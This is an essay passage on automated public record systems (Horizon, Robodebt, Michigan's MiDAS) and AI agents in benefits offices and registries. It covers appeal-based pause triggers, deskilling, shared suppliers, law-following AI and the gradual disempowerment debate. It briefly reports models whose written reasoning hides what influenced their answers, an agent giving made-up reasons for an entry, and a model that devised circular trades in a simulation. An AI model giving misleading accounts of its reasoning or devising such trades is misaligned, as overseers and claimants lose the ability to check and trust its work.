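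By August 2015 MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the state reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93 per cent. A later review covered more than 62,000 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. The state reversed about 44,000 of these, or 70 per cent, and agreed to refund $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). The two reviews covered different groups, so the well-known 93 per cent figure can't be assumed to hold for every fraud finding the agency made.

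One cause was missing data. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records that point to a major fault in importing data, so the system often lacked the information it needed to decide whether somebody had committed fraud. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) found that there had been no overpayment in 5 per cent of the reversals counted by May 2017.

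Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) summarises two state audits from 2016. In one, the auditor found that appeals had confirmed fraud only 8 per cent of the time. In the other, he found that the state unemployment agency had failed to notify accused people properly in 2014, so many couldn't appeal in time.

### Why correction took so long

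In all three cases, the institution acted on the record before checking it. The postmaster, benefit recipient or unemployed worker then had to prove the record was wrong, usually without the data needed to do so. Postmasters couldn't inspect Horizon, and people flagged by MiDAS often didn't know what they were accused of doing.

The institutions also treated each objection as a separate dispute. Australian tribunals rejected income averaging in numerous individual cases, so those people could escape their debts, but the government kept using the method for everyone else. In Michigan, the outcomes of appeals were a clear sign that the system was failing, yet thousands of findings stood because nobody had appealed them. An institution that assumes unappealed findings are correct would have counted most of those 44,000 false accusations as successes.

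People who doubted the systems had little influence. In 2015 the Post Office dismissed Second Sight, an independent firm investigating Horizon. In Australia, ministers dismissed repeated warnings from public servants and lawyers, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. This is a political statement about a rival government, but the Royal Commission also criticised several ministers. In Michigan, the system ran without human intervention, so few employees were in a position to notice anything wrong.

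The financial benefit probably made the doubts easier to ignore. The Post Office collected money to cover shortfalls, and Robodebt was expected to produce savings. Michigan's agency had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and an auditor had criticised it for overlooking overpayments (Ford School, 2024). Errors that bring in money don't cause a deficit, so an institution has to look for them deliberately.

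### What a working remedy needs

Suppose an AI agent enters the rent on Anna Weber's flat as €560 instead of €650, and her housing benefit falls by €60 a month. The table shows what she would need to get the error corrected, and what happened to other people who lacked it.

| What Anna needs | How the office could provide it | What happened without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | A letter that reaches her before the payment falls | People in Michigan missed the deadline for appeals |
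| Reasons | "We recorded your rent as €560. It was €650 before." | People in Michigan didn't properly learn why the agency accused them |
| The entry and its source | A copy of the entry and of the page in the lease | Postmasters couldn't show that a shortfall was false |
| A person with power to change the entry | A named officer who can restore €650 the same day | MiDAS issued fraud findings with nobody checking them |
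| A search for similar errors | A check of other leases in the same format | Australians who didn't appeal kept their false debts |
| A pause if too many entries are wrong | No more automatic reductions until staff find the cause | Robodebt continued for about three years after heavy criticism |

If Anna objects, the office should have to support its figure from the lease and keep paying the old amount until it does. If the review takes two months and the office turns out to be right, it will have overpaid €120 and can ask for the money back. But if the office cuts the payment first and turns out to be wrong, she may already have fallen behind with her rent. Some entries can't simply stay as they were during a dispute. In a land register, a note that somebody disputes the title would at least warn a buyer before he pays.

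The officer who hears Anna's objection may be able to correct her rent but not the instruction that made the agent misread it, so she needs a way to report the fault to somebody who can change the instruction. That person should have to record what they did. Staff can use the log to find the entries the agent made from similar leases and correct them even if the other tenants never complain, as Michigan eventually did for people who had never appealed.

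A search should also cover records that other bodies created from the incorrect ones. With the Post Office's support, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions prosecuted about 100 postmasters for benefit fraud. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports complaints in July 2026 that the department was still slow to review those cases.

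The institution that made the mistake may not be the best one to decide what its victims receive. The Horizon Inquiry recommended a permanent public body to design and run redress schemes for people wronged by public bodies. The institution at fault would still have to pay. A permanent body could use the same staff and procedures after each failure, whereas the Post Office and the government had to build several schemes while people waited.

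### When complaints should stop the system

An office can decide in advance how many successful appeals in a month will pause its AI system. If it normally loses 20 appeals a month and the appeals are unrelated, pausing the system at 34 will cause a false alarm only about once in 30 years.

How well a monthly count of successful appeals detects faults depends on how many people appeal. Suppose one in ten people with a wrong decision appeals and wins. A new fault that affects 200 people a month adds 20 successful appeals, and the total will probably pass the limit of 34 in the first month. A fault that affects 50 people a month adds only 5, so the chance of reaching the limit is about 5 per cent each month, and the fault could easily continue for more than a year.

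Counting appeals by type helps catch smaller faults. If the office normally loses one appeal a month about misread leases and a fault adds five more, an alarm set at five losses would catch the fault in its first month about 70 per cent of the time. But the office can't divide its appeals too finely, because each category adds false alarms. With 20 such categories, it would have about one a year.

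A high share of successful appeals is a useful second trigger for pausing the system. In Michigan, where appeals confirmed fraud only 8 per cent of the time, a few dozen cases would have been enough to justify a pause. Someone outside the department running the system should have the power to lift the pause, because the department's managers may be under pressure to meet a savings target.

### Reasons written by an AI agent

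Robodebt's method was wrong, but a lawyer could describe it in a sentence and show a court exactly how it produced a debt. An AI agent might write in Anna's file that "the rent is €560 according to section 3 of the lease". The agent may have taken the figure from another document and written this explanation afterwards, even though it looks like a better explanation than most computer systems give.

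Researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested this kind of mismatch in 2025. They gave models questions with a hint about the answer and examined the cases in which the hint changed a model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent. Both models are now old, and newer ones may mention such influences more often. But models in this year's *FinBalance* accounting test often cited the wrong documents even when their entries were correct.

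An office can test the agent's stated reason for an entry by changing the text the agent cites. If staff edit section 3 in a copy of the lease to read €700 and the agent still enters €560, section 3 was not the source. Anna can't run this test, so she needs the lease and the log as well as the agent's explanation. The officer who reviews her case should read the lease first, as when checking a sample.

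PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project on AI in criminal justice, argues that two rules on computer evidence, section 69 and the presumption that replaced it, are out of date for systems that work with probabilities. An agent that misreads one lease in 200 may be working as its developer expects, so proof that the system was operating properly would do little to show whether it read Anna's lease correctly. A court would also need to know how often the system is wrong on documents like hers, and to compare the entry with the lease itself.

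AI may also affect what evidence a defendant gets to see. In July 2026 Britain's Home Office announced that police would use AI to identify, sort and compile files for disclosure. It planned a pilot of AI summaries and national use by 2027. This could save a lot of work because some fraud cases involve more than four million documents. But Solicitors Journal's *AI to transform police disclosure process* quotes a defence lawyer who fears "a 'computer says no' culture" if nobody is clearly accountable. In a case like Horizon, one engineer's note about a bug could be the only evidence that helps the accused. A system that finds 99 per cent of relevant documents may still miss that note, so the defence should be able to run its own searches.

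### Appeals that cost almost nothing to write

AI also makes it easier to object. A British service launched in 2025 uses AI to find grounds for opposing a planning application and draft the objection within minutes. People without a lawyer already use AI to write court documents, as the database of invented citations shows. A housing benefit appeal letter is simpler than a planning objection or a court document.

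This could help people like those in Michigan who never appealed, but it could also overwhelm the staff who have to answer.

| | Before AI-written appeals | With AI-written appeals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appeals from people with a wrong decision | 100 | 600 |
| Appeals from people with a correct decision | 100 | 1,800 |
| Share of appeals that should succeed | 50% | 25% |

The office can correct six times as many mistakes, but a manager who looks only at the success rate of appeals might conclude that its decisions had improved. The limits for pausing the system also become unreliable, because the number of appeals now depends partly on how easy they are to write.

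If staff can read only 400 appeals a year carefully, the office can begin with a random sample. Reading 200 of the 2,400 would show that about a quarter should succeed, give or take about 6 percentage points, which means that between about 460 and 740 appeals were justified. The office could use this estimate to ask for more staff or make fewer automatic decisions. It could also group the appeals by the entry in dispute, so that one officer deals with all the misread leases.

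Letting an AI system grant simple appeals but not refuse any is safer than letting it decide them all, because a model that repeats the original misreading would reject Anna's appeal with a convincing letter. If the system finds €650 in the lease and €560 in the file, it can correct the entry and pay her the difference. An officer decides every other case. Some people would try to exploit this with forged leases, so staff would also need to check a sample of the appeals the system granted.

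## What an institution risks when people no longer hold the role

Remedies for a wrong entry depend on somebody who can read a lease and see that the AI system misread it. If the system in Anna Weber's benefits office becomes so accurate that it hardly ever makes such mistakes, the office has little reason to keep officers who can do the work by hand. Doing without them may save a lot of money, but the office can also lose things that an error rate doesn't measure.

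### Staff who can no longer judge an entry

An officer who has recorded rents for ten years knows that some leases include heating in the rent and others don't. A new officer who only approves the system's entries has less chance to learn this. An institution can therefore lose this knowledge through ordinary turnover, even if nobody forgets anything. If 10 per cent of staff leave each year, 59 per cent of those who once did the work by hand remain after five years and 35 per cent after ten.

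Staff who stay can also lose skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), the best-known measurement of this, studied four Polish centres where experienced doctors had started using AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. It counted only examinations done without AI. In the three months before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4 per cent of 648 patients, a drop of about a fifth. Patients weren't assigned at random, so something else may explain part of the drop.

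Some skills last longer than others without practice. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with some of the automation turned off. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were and recognising a failed instrument. Similarly, after years of approving entries, a benefits officer might still copy a rent figure correctly but no longer notice when a lease and a bank statement contradict each other.

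*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2023) describes the closest case to record-keeping, an accounting firm whose employees had relied for years on software to track clients' long-term assets, such as machinery. They stopped following how the software reached its figures, although they were still responsible for them. Their loss of understanding became obvious when the firm stopped using the software. We can't tell from one firm how common such losses are or how quickly they happen.

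Institutions can let many skills go, such as copperplate handwriting in a land registry. But a registry still needs people who can judge a disputed entry, and enough people to handle urgent cases if the system stops. Officers can stay in practice for both by processing some real cases from the original documents without seeing the system's results. The office can also measure the system's error rate by comparing its results with theirs.

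### When many institutions share a supplier

Suppose 100 benefits offices each face a 1 per cent chance a year that an update seriously damages their system. If they use separate systems whose faults are unrelated, about one office fails in an average year, and its neighbours can lend it staff. If they all use the same system, the average number of failures is the same, but all 100 offices fail together about once in 100 years, and none has staff to lend.

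A fault in ordinary software has already disrupted many institutions at once. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff at airlines, hospitals and public offices had to repair many of the machines by hand, which took days.

A shared AI system can also repeat the same misreading of a rule in every office that uses it. If a benefits office and the tribunal that hears its appeals use the same model, a claimant may get the same mistake twice. Buying from different companies helps less than one would expect, since strong models from different suppliers often make the same errors. But 100 offices sharing a system are likely to discover a fault sooner than one office would, and the supplier can fix it for all of them at once.

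The supplier can charge more as the office loses alternatives. Suppose the office would have to spend $2 million on recruitment and training to go back to human staff, who would otherwise cost the same as the AI system. The supplier could then raise its charges by almost $2 million over the life of a contract before switching back became cheaper. It might also withdraw an old model that the office has tested thoroughly. A contract can limit price rises and require notice of changes, but it gives little protection if the supplier goes bankrupt.

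### Officials who refuse an order

A ruler who wants to falsify a record usually needs other people to do it. Suppose a minister orders a land registry to remove 10,000 political opponents from the register, and the work takes 50 clerks. If each clerk has a 5 per cent chance of refusing or telling a journalist, the chance that at least one does so is 92 per cent. If an AI system makes the changes and only three employees know about them, the chance falls to 14 per cent. These figures assume that each person decides independently. If they all fear the same punishment, they may all stay silent.

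Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the need for people's cooperation limits every government. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow the government. AI systems attract rulers partly because systems they can control don't take bribes, build up power of their own or object on grounds of conscience. This obedience prevents petty corruption, but it would also make it easier for a ruler to commit a large abuse.

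It is easy to overestimate how willing people are to refuse. Some employees of the Post Office and Fujitsu knew that Horizon could produce false shortfalls, yet the prosecutions continued for years. Some Australian public servants warned about Robodebt, and the scheme still went ahead. But in both cases, people who had worked at these institutions could later give evidence about what managers knew and when.

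AI systems can also refuse. In the simulated coffee supply chain, Claude Sonnet 5.5 turned down circular trades that GPT-6 Astra had devised. But an institution that dislikes a model's refusals can replace the model, which won't tell the press why it was replaced.

### Building AI systems to follow the law

One response is to design AI agents to refuse illegal actions, even if these would benefit the people they work for. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) sets out this proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues. The idea comes from the law of agency, under which an employee who breaks the law on her employer's instructions is still answerable for it. Without such a rule, employers could profit from harm by having somebody else cause it. An AI agent can't be punished like an employee, so the proposal has to rely on how developers build the agent.

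Three officials who departed from what others expected of them show what such a system could replace.

| Official | What the official did | What a law-following system would probably do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Georgia's secretary of state, 2021 | Declined President Trump's request to find 11,780 votes, enough to change the state's election result | Decline, if it recognised the request as unlawful |
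| A county clerk in Kentucky, 2015 | Refused marriage licences after the Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples could marry | Issue the licences |
| Japan's vice-consul in Lithuania, 1940 | Issued about 2,000 transit visas, mostly to Jewish refugees, many of whom didn't meet his ministry's conditions | Refuse many of the visas |

The Kentucky couples would have been better off with an AI system that followed the law, but many of the refugees might have died under one. Such a system protects people only as well as the law does, and a ruler who controls the legislature can change the law.

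*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that lawmakers wrote existing laws for people, and that some actions that are harmless when one person does them could cause damage when AI agents do them at great speed or scale. For example, looking up a neighbour's property title is lawful, but an agent that looked up every title in the country could build a list of everyone who lives alone in an expensive house. It also notes that many laws depend on intent, which is hard to apply to software. The law may therefore have to change as AI systems change.

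Institutions may not wait for developers to solve these problems. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) recalls a prediction that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe, and observes that society hasn't done so. In the meantime, a registry can make refusals harder to hide by having the software report each one to an outside auditor and requiring a second body's consent before anyone overrides it.

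### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit and colleagues extend the point about officials to society as a whole. They argue that people could lose control of their institutions without any AI system rebelling or any sudden jump in its abilities. The argument has six steps:

1. States, markets and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
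2. People influence them deliberately, for instance by voting, and also without trying, because institutions need their work and cooperation.
3. If AI systems do the work, institutions need people less, and both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one area spreads to others. A company that profits from automation, for example, can spend the money on lobbying against limits on it.
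6. People could eventually become unable to influence what happens to them, perhaps permanently.

The argument depends mostly on its second and third steps, which Kulveit and colleagues support with the history of taxation and war. States that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had reason to provide schools and extend political rights. In *rentier states*, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, governments depend less on taxpayers and can more easily ignore them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave similarly.

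"Gradual Disempowerment" accepts that life in such a state could look good for a long time, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass and what existing laws meant. According to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed co-author David Duvenaud, the paper's argument holds even if developers succeed in making AI systems do what people want. For example, a benefits office's AI system could follow its instructions perfectly while the office had less and less reason to care about claimants.

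The argument is about what happens if most institutions automate these roles, each for its own sensible reasons. One automated registry wouldn't bring any of this about. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure human influence, for instance by tracking how many major company decisions are made mainly by AI systems. A registry could publish the share of its entries and refusals that no person had judged.

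### Where critics reject it

The evidence for the second step is mixed. Norway has large oil revenues and a responsive government, though it was a democracy before it found oil. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make them less democratic. Other researchers dispute this, especially for oil since about 1980.

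Retired people are another difficulty for the argument. Most no longer work, yet many governments treat them generously because they vote. Voting can evidently protect people whose work nobody needs. But these governments still need the work and taxes of pensioners' children, so the example doesn't show what would happen if a government needed hardly anyone's work or taxes.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, mainly attacks the fifth step. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe effects that reinforce each other but leave out those that would slow the process, such as protest, political conflict and organised resistance. People respond to what they believe is coming as well as to what has happened. A rumour that a bank is failing can ruin a sound bank, because customers rush to withdraw their money. In the same way, fear of AI could cause a political upheaval,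 which Jedlička calls a *social singularity*, long before AI systems run the state.

This criticism is right about the emphasis but somewhat unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They argue that automation would weaken it, because strikes lose their force when employers don't need the strikers, and AI surveillance could stop protests early. The earlier scandals give each side some support. About 555 postmasters organised, sued and won, but by then the Post Office had been using Horizon for almost twenty years.

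*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions the third and sixth steps. It argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so handing decisions to AI systems that reliably serve human interests could be a good outcome, and refusing to do so could be a serious mistake. It also raises the possibility that society could deal with these problems as they appear, whereas an AI takeover or a coup might be noticed too late to respond.

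The first objection depends on whose interests the AI systems serve, since a system that faithfully serves a ministry doesn't necessarily serve the people who depend on the ministry. The second objection is persuasive as long as institutions can take the work back when they notice a problem. Noticing a problem won't help them much if they have dismissed the staff who did the work and can't read their own records without the supplier.

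### Hartzog and Silbey's three charges

Hartzog and Silbey, law professors at Boston University, go further than Kulveit and colleagues. In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), they call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". Their main examples are the rule of law, universities and the press. Hendrix (2026), in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, reports their view that most of the harm comes from AI working as its makers intend. Their argument therefore applies even to an AI system that keeps accurate records.

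Hartzog and Silbey first argue that AI erodes expertise. People have to spend time finding and fixing an AI system's mistakes. When the system is right, they practise less, and experienced employees no longer pass their knowledge on to their successors. As evidence of lost skill, Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey in which office workers reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used AI. The colonoscopy study is better support for this argument, because a survey of reported effort can't show that anyone became less skilled.

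The second charge is that AI short-circuits decisions. A rule inside a model is hard to see, so people can't discuss it, object to it or make a sensible exception. Hartzog and Silbey imagine a taxpayer who receives a demand for $100,000 because an AI system calculated that she owed it. Nobody at the tax office can explain the calculation, so she can't challenge the reasons or predict how the office would treat somebody in the same position.

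One argument for keeping people in these roles is that institutions need people with the courage to disobey. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, disobeyed his orders by not reporting an attack. He was right because the alarm was false, so his case supports human review of unreliable systems more than it supports disobeying accurate ones.

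Hartzog and Silbey's third charge is that AI isolates people. An officer who asks the system about an odd lease no longer asks the colleague at the next desk, and the two have fewer chances to disagree about what the rule should be. They cite a survey of people who had received poor AI-generated work from colleagues. About half then saw the colleague as less capable, and 42 per cent as less trustworthy. These findings concern poor work, so they are weak evidence about the effects of a system that does good work.

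Better design could answer some of these criticisms. Hartzog and Silbey discuss a proposal by Schmitz and Bryson to allow AI in a public office if particular people remain accountable, staff can verify that the system works, and it doesn't undermine the office's legitimacy. Hartzog and Silbey reply that managers under pressure to save money will weaken these safeguards. Michigan's fraud system ran without human intervention, but Hartzog and Silbey give no reason to think that every institution must do the same.

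In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, Marcus praises Hartzog and Silbey's paper but says its criticism is really about current approaches to AI and its title should say "generative AI". That would be too narrow, because the paper explicitly includes facial recognition and other systems that predict or decide without generating text.

### Human offices also fail

Andrew Perlman, a law school dean, replies that Hartzog and Silbey never say what they are comparing AI with. According to his abstract, reproduced in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, they seem to compare AI with institutions as they should work.

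Offices staffed by people make many mistakes. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that errors in food stamp payments came to 10.93 per cent of the money paid out in the 2024 financial year. This includes underpayments as well as overpayments, and mistakes by claimants as well as staff. Offices can also be very slow. India's courts have more than 50 million cases waiting. In Transparency International's *Global Corruption Barometer* for 2013, 21 per cent of people who had dealt with land services in the past year said their household had paid a bribe for them. For courts, the figure was 24 per cent.

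These figures don't show that AI would do better. Software already handles part of the food stamp work, a court may be slow because it has too few judges, and whoever controls an AI land registry could still take bribes. But a country where one household in five has to bribe the land office has less to lose from automation than one with honest registrars.

AI may also help people who currently get no service. A review by Paul Horwitz on Jotwell, a legal scholarship site, quotes Perlman's point that many people must choose between imperfect AI help and no help, rather than between AI and a competent lawyer. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans get no legal help, or not enough, for 92 per cent of their serious civil legal problems. An AI system that helped somebody appeal against a benefit cut could make the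 benefits office more accountable, even if the appeal letter was mediocre.

Horwitz points out that Perlman used Claude to draft his reply, and that deans have commercial reasons to favour AI. He also thinks Perlman partly misses the point, because Hartzog and Silbey care about how people in an institution work together and why others accept its authority, as well as what it produces. In his view, trust in institutions was falling before AI arrived, and AI may speed up that decline. Resisting technology can be dangerous too, and he recalls a strike by New York's newspaper typesetters that failed to keep computers out and helped put four newspapers out of business.

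Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI spreads only as fast as people and organisations can change how they work, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, which is a reason to expect more time to adapt. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. Laws can slow adoption further, as in Germany, where they bar fully automated decisions in some cases.

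Adoption may be slow on average but still fast in a particular office. Michigan handed fraud decisions to software in 2013, long before most public agencies did anything similar. Lawmakers can also change their minds, as the EU did when it postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. Slow adoption gives other institutions time to learn from early mistakes, but it doesn't protect people who rely on the offices that automate first.

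Perlman weighs costs against benefits, while Horwitz reads Hartzog and Silbey as arguing for precaution because the damage could be catastrophic and permanent. For a single office, much of this disagreement depends on whether its staff can take the work back from the AI system.

### Testing whether a handover can be undone

An office can test this before the handover and regularly afterwards.

| What the office needs | How to test it |
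| --- | --- |
| Staff who can do the work | Have officers process 200 new cases without AI, and compare their speed and errors with figures from before the handover |
| Records it can read without the supplier | Export all the files and have another company rebuild 50 of them using only the export |
| A working manual procedure | Switch the AI system off for two working days and count the cases that staff complete |
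| A real decision about whether to continue | Set a date on which the system's authority ends unless a named person renews it |

Suppose 40 officers used to process 1,000 applications a week, and the office keeps 10 of them after handing the work to an AI system. Those 10 can process 250 a week, so if the system fails for four weeks, 3,000 applications will be waiting at the end. But if only 200 a week are urgent, such as claims from families facing eviction, the officers can process all of those and 50 others. Ten officers are therefore enough for a month's outage, but too few if the office ends its contract for the system, because the backlog would keep growing by 750 applications a week.

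The officers who are kept on can process 250 ordinary applications a week all year round. The office therefore gives up only about a quarter of the savings in officers' time, and it can compare their work with the AI system's without using any more of that time.

The exported records need to include earlier versions of each entry, the log and an explanation of every field, because an officer couldn't answer an appeal from a list of current awards alone. The office should also keep its own copies of the system's instructions and test cases, and store everything in more than one place. In September 2025, a fire at a government data centre in South Korea destroyed about 858 terabytes of officials' files that had no outside backup.

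Officers can prepare for a planned two-day test, so the office should repeat it without warning once the first one has gone well. It should choose a time when a delay won't hold up anyone's rent. If each officer completes 15 cases a week instead of 25, the ten of them can handle only 150 of the 200 urgent cases. The office then has to retrain them or keep more people.

The renewal date matters because an arrangement that works tolerably well tends to continue without anyone deciding to continue it. The person who decides whether to renew should come from outside the department that runs the system, and should see the results of these tests along with the error rates and appeals. If hiring and training 30 officers takes nine months, she has to decide at least nine months before the contract ends. If she decides later, stopping would leave claimants unpaid, so she would have to renew regardless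 of the test results.
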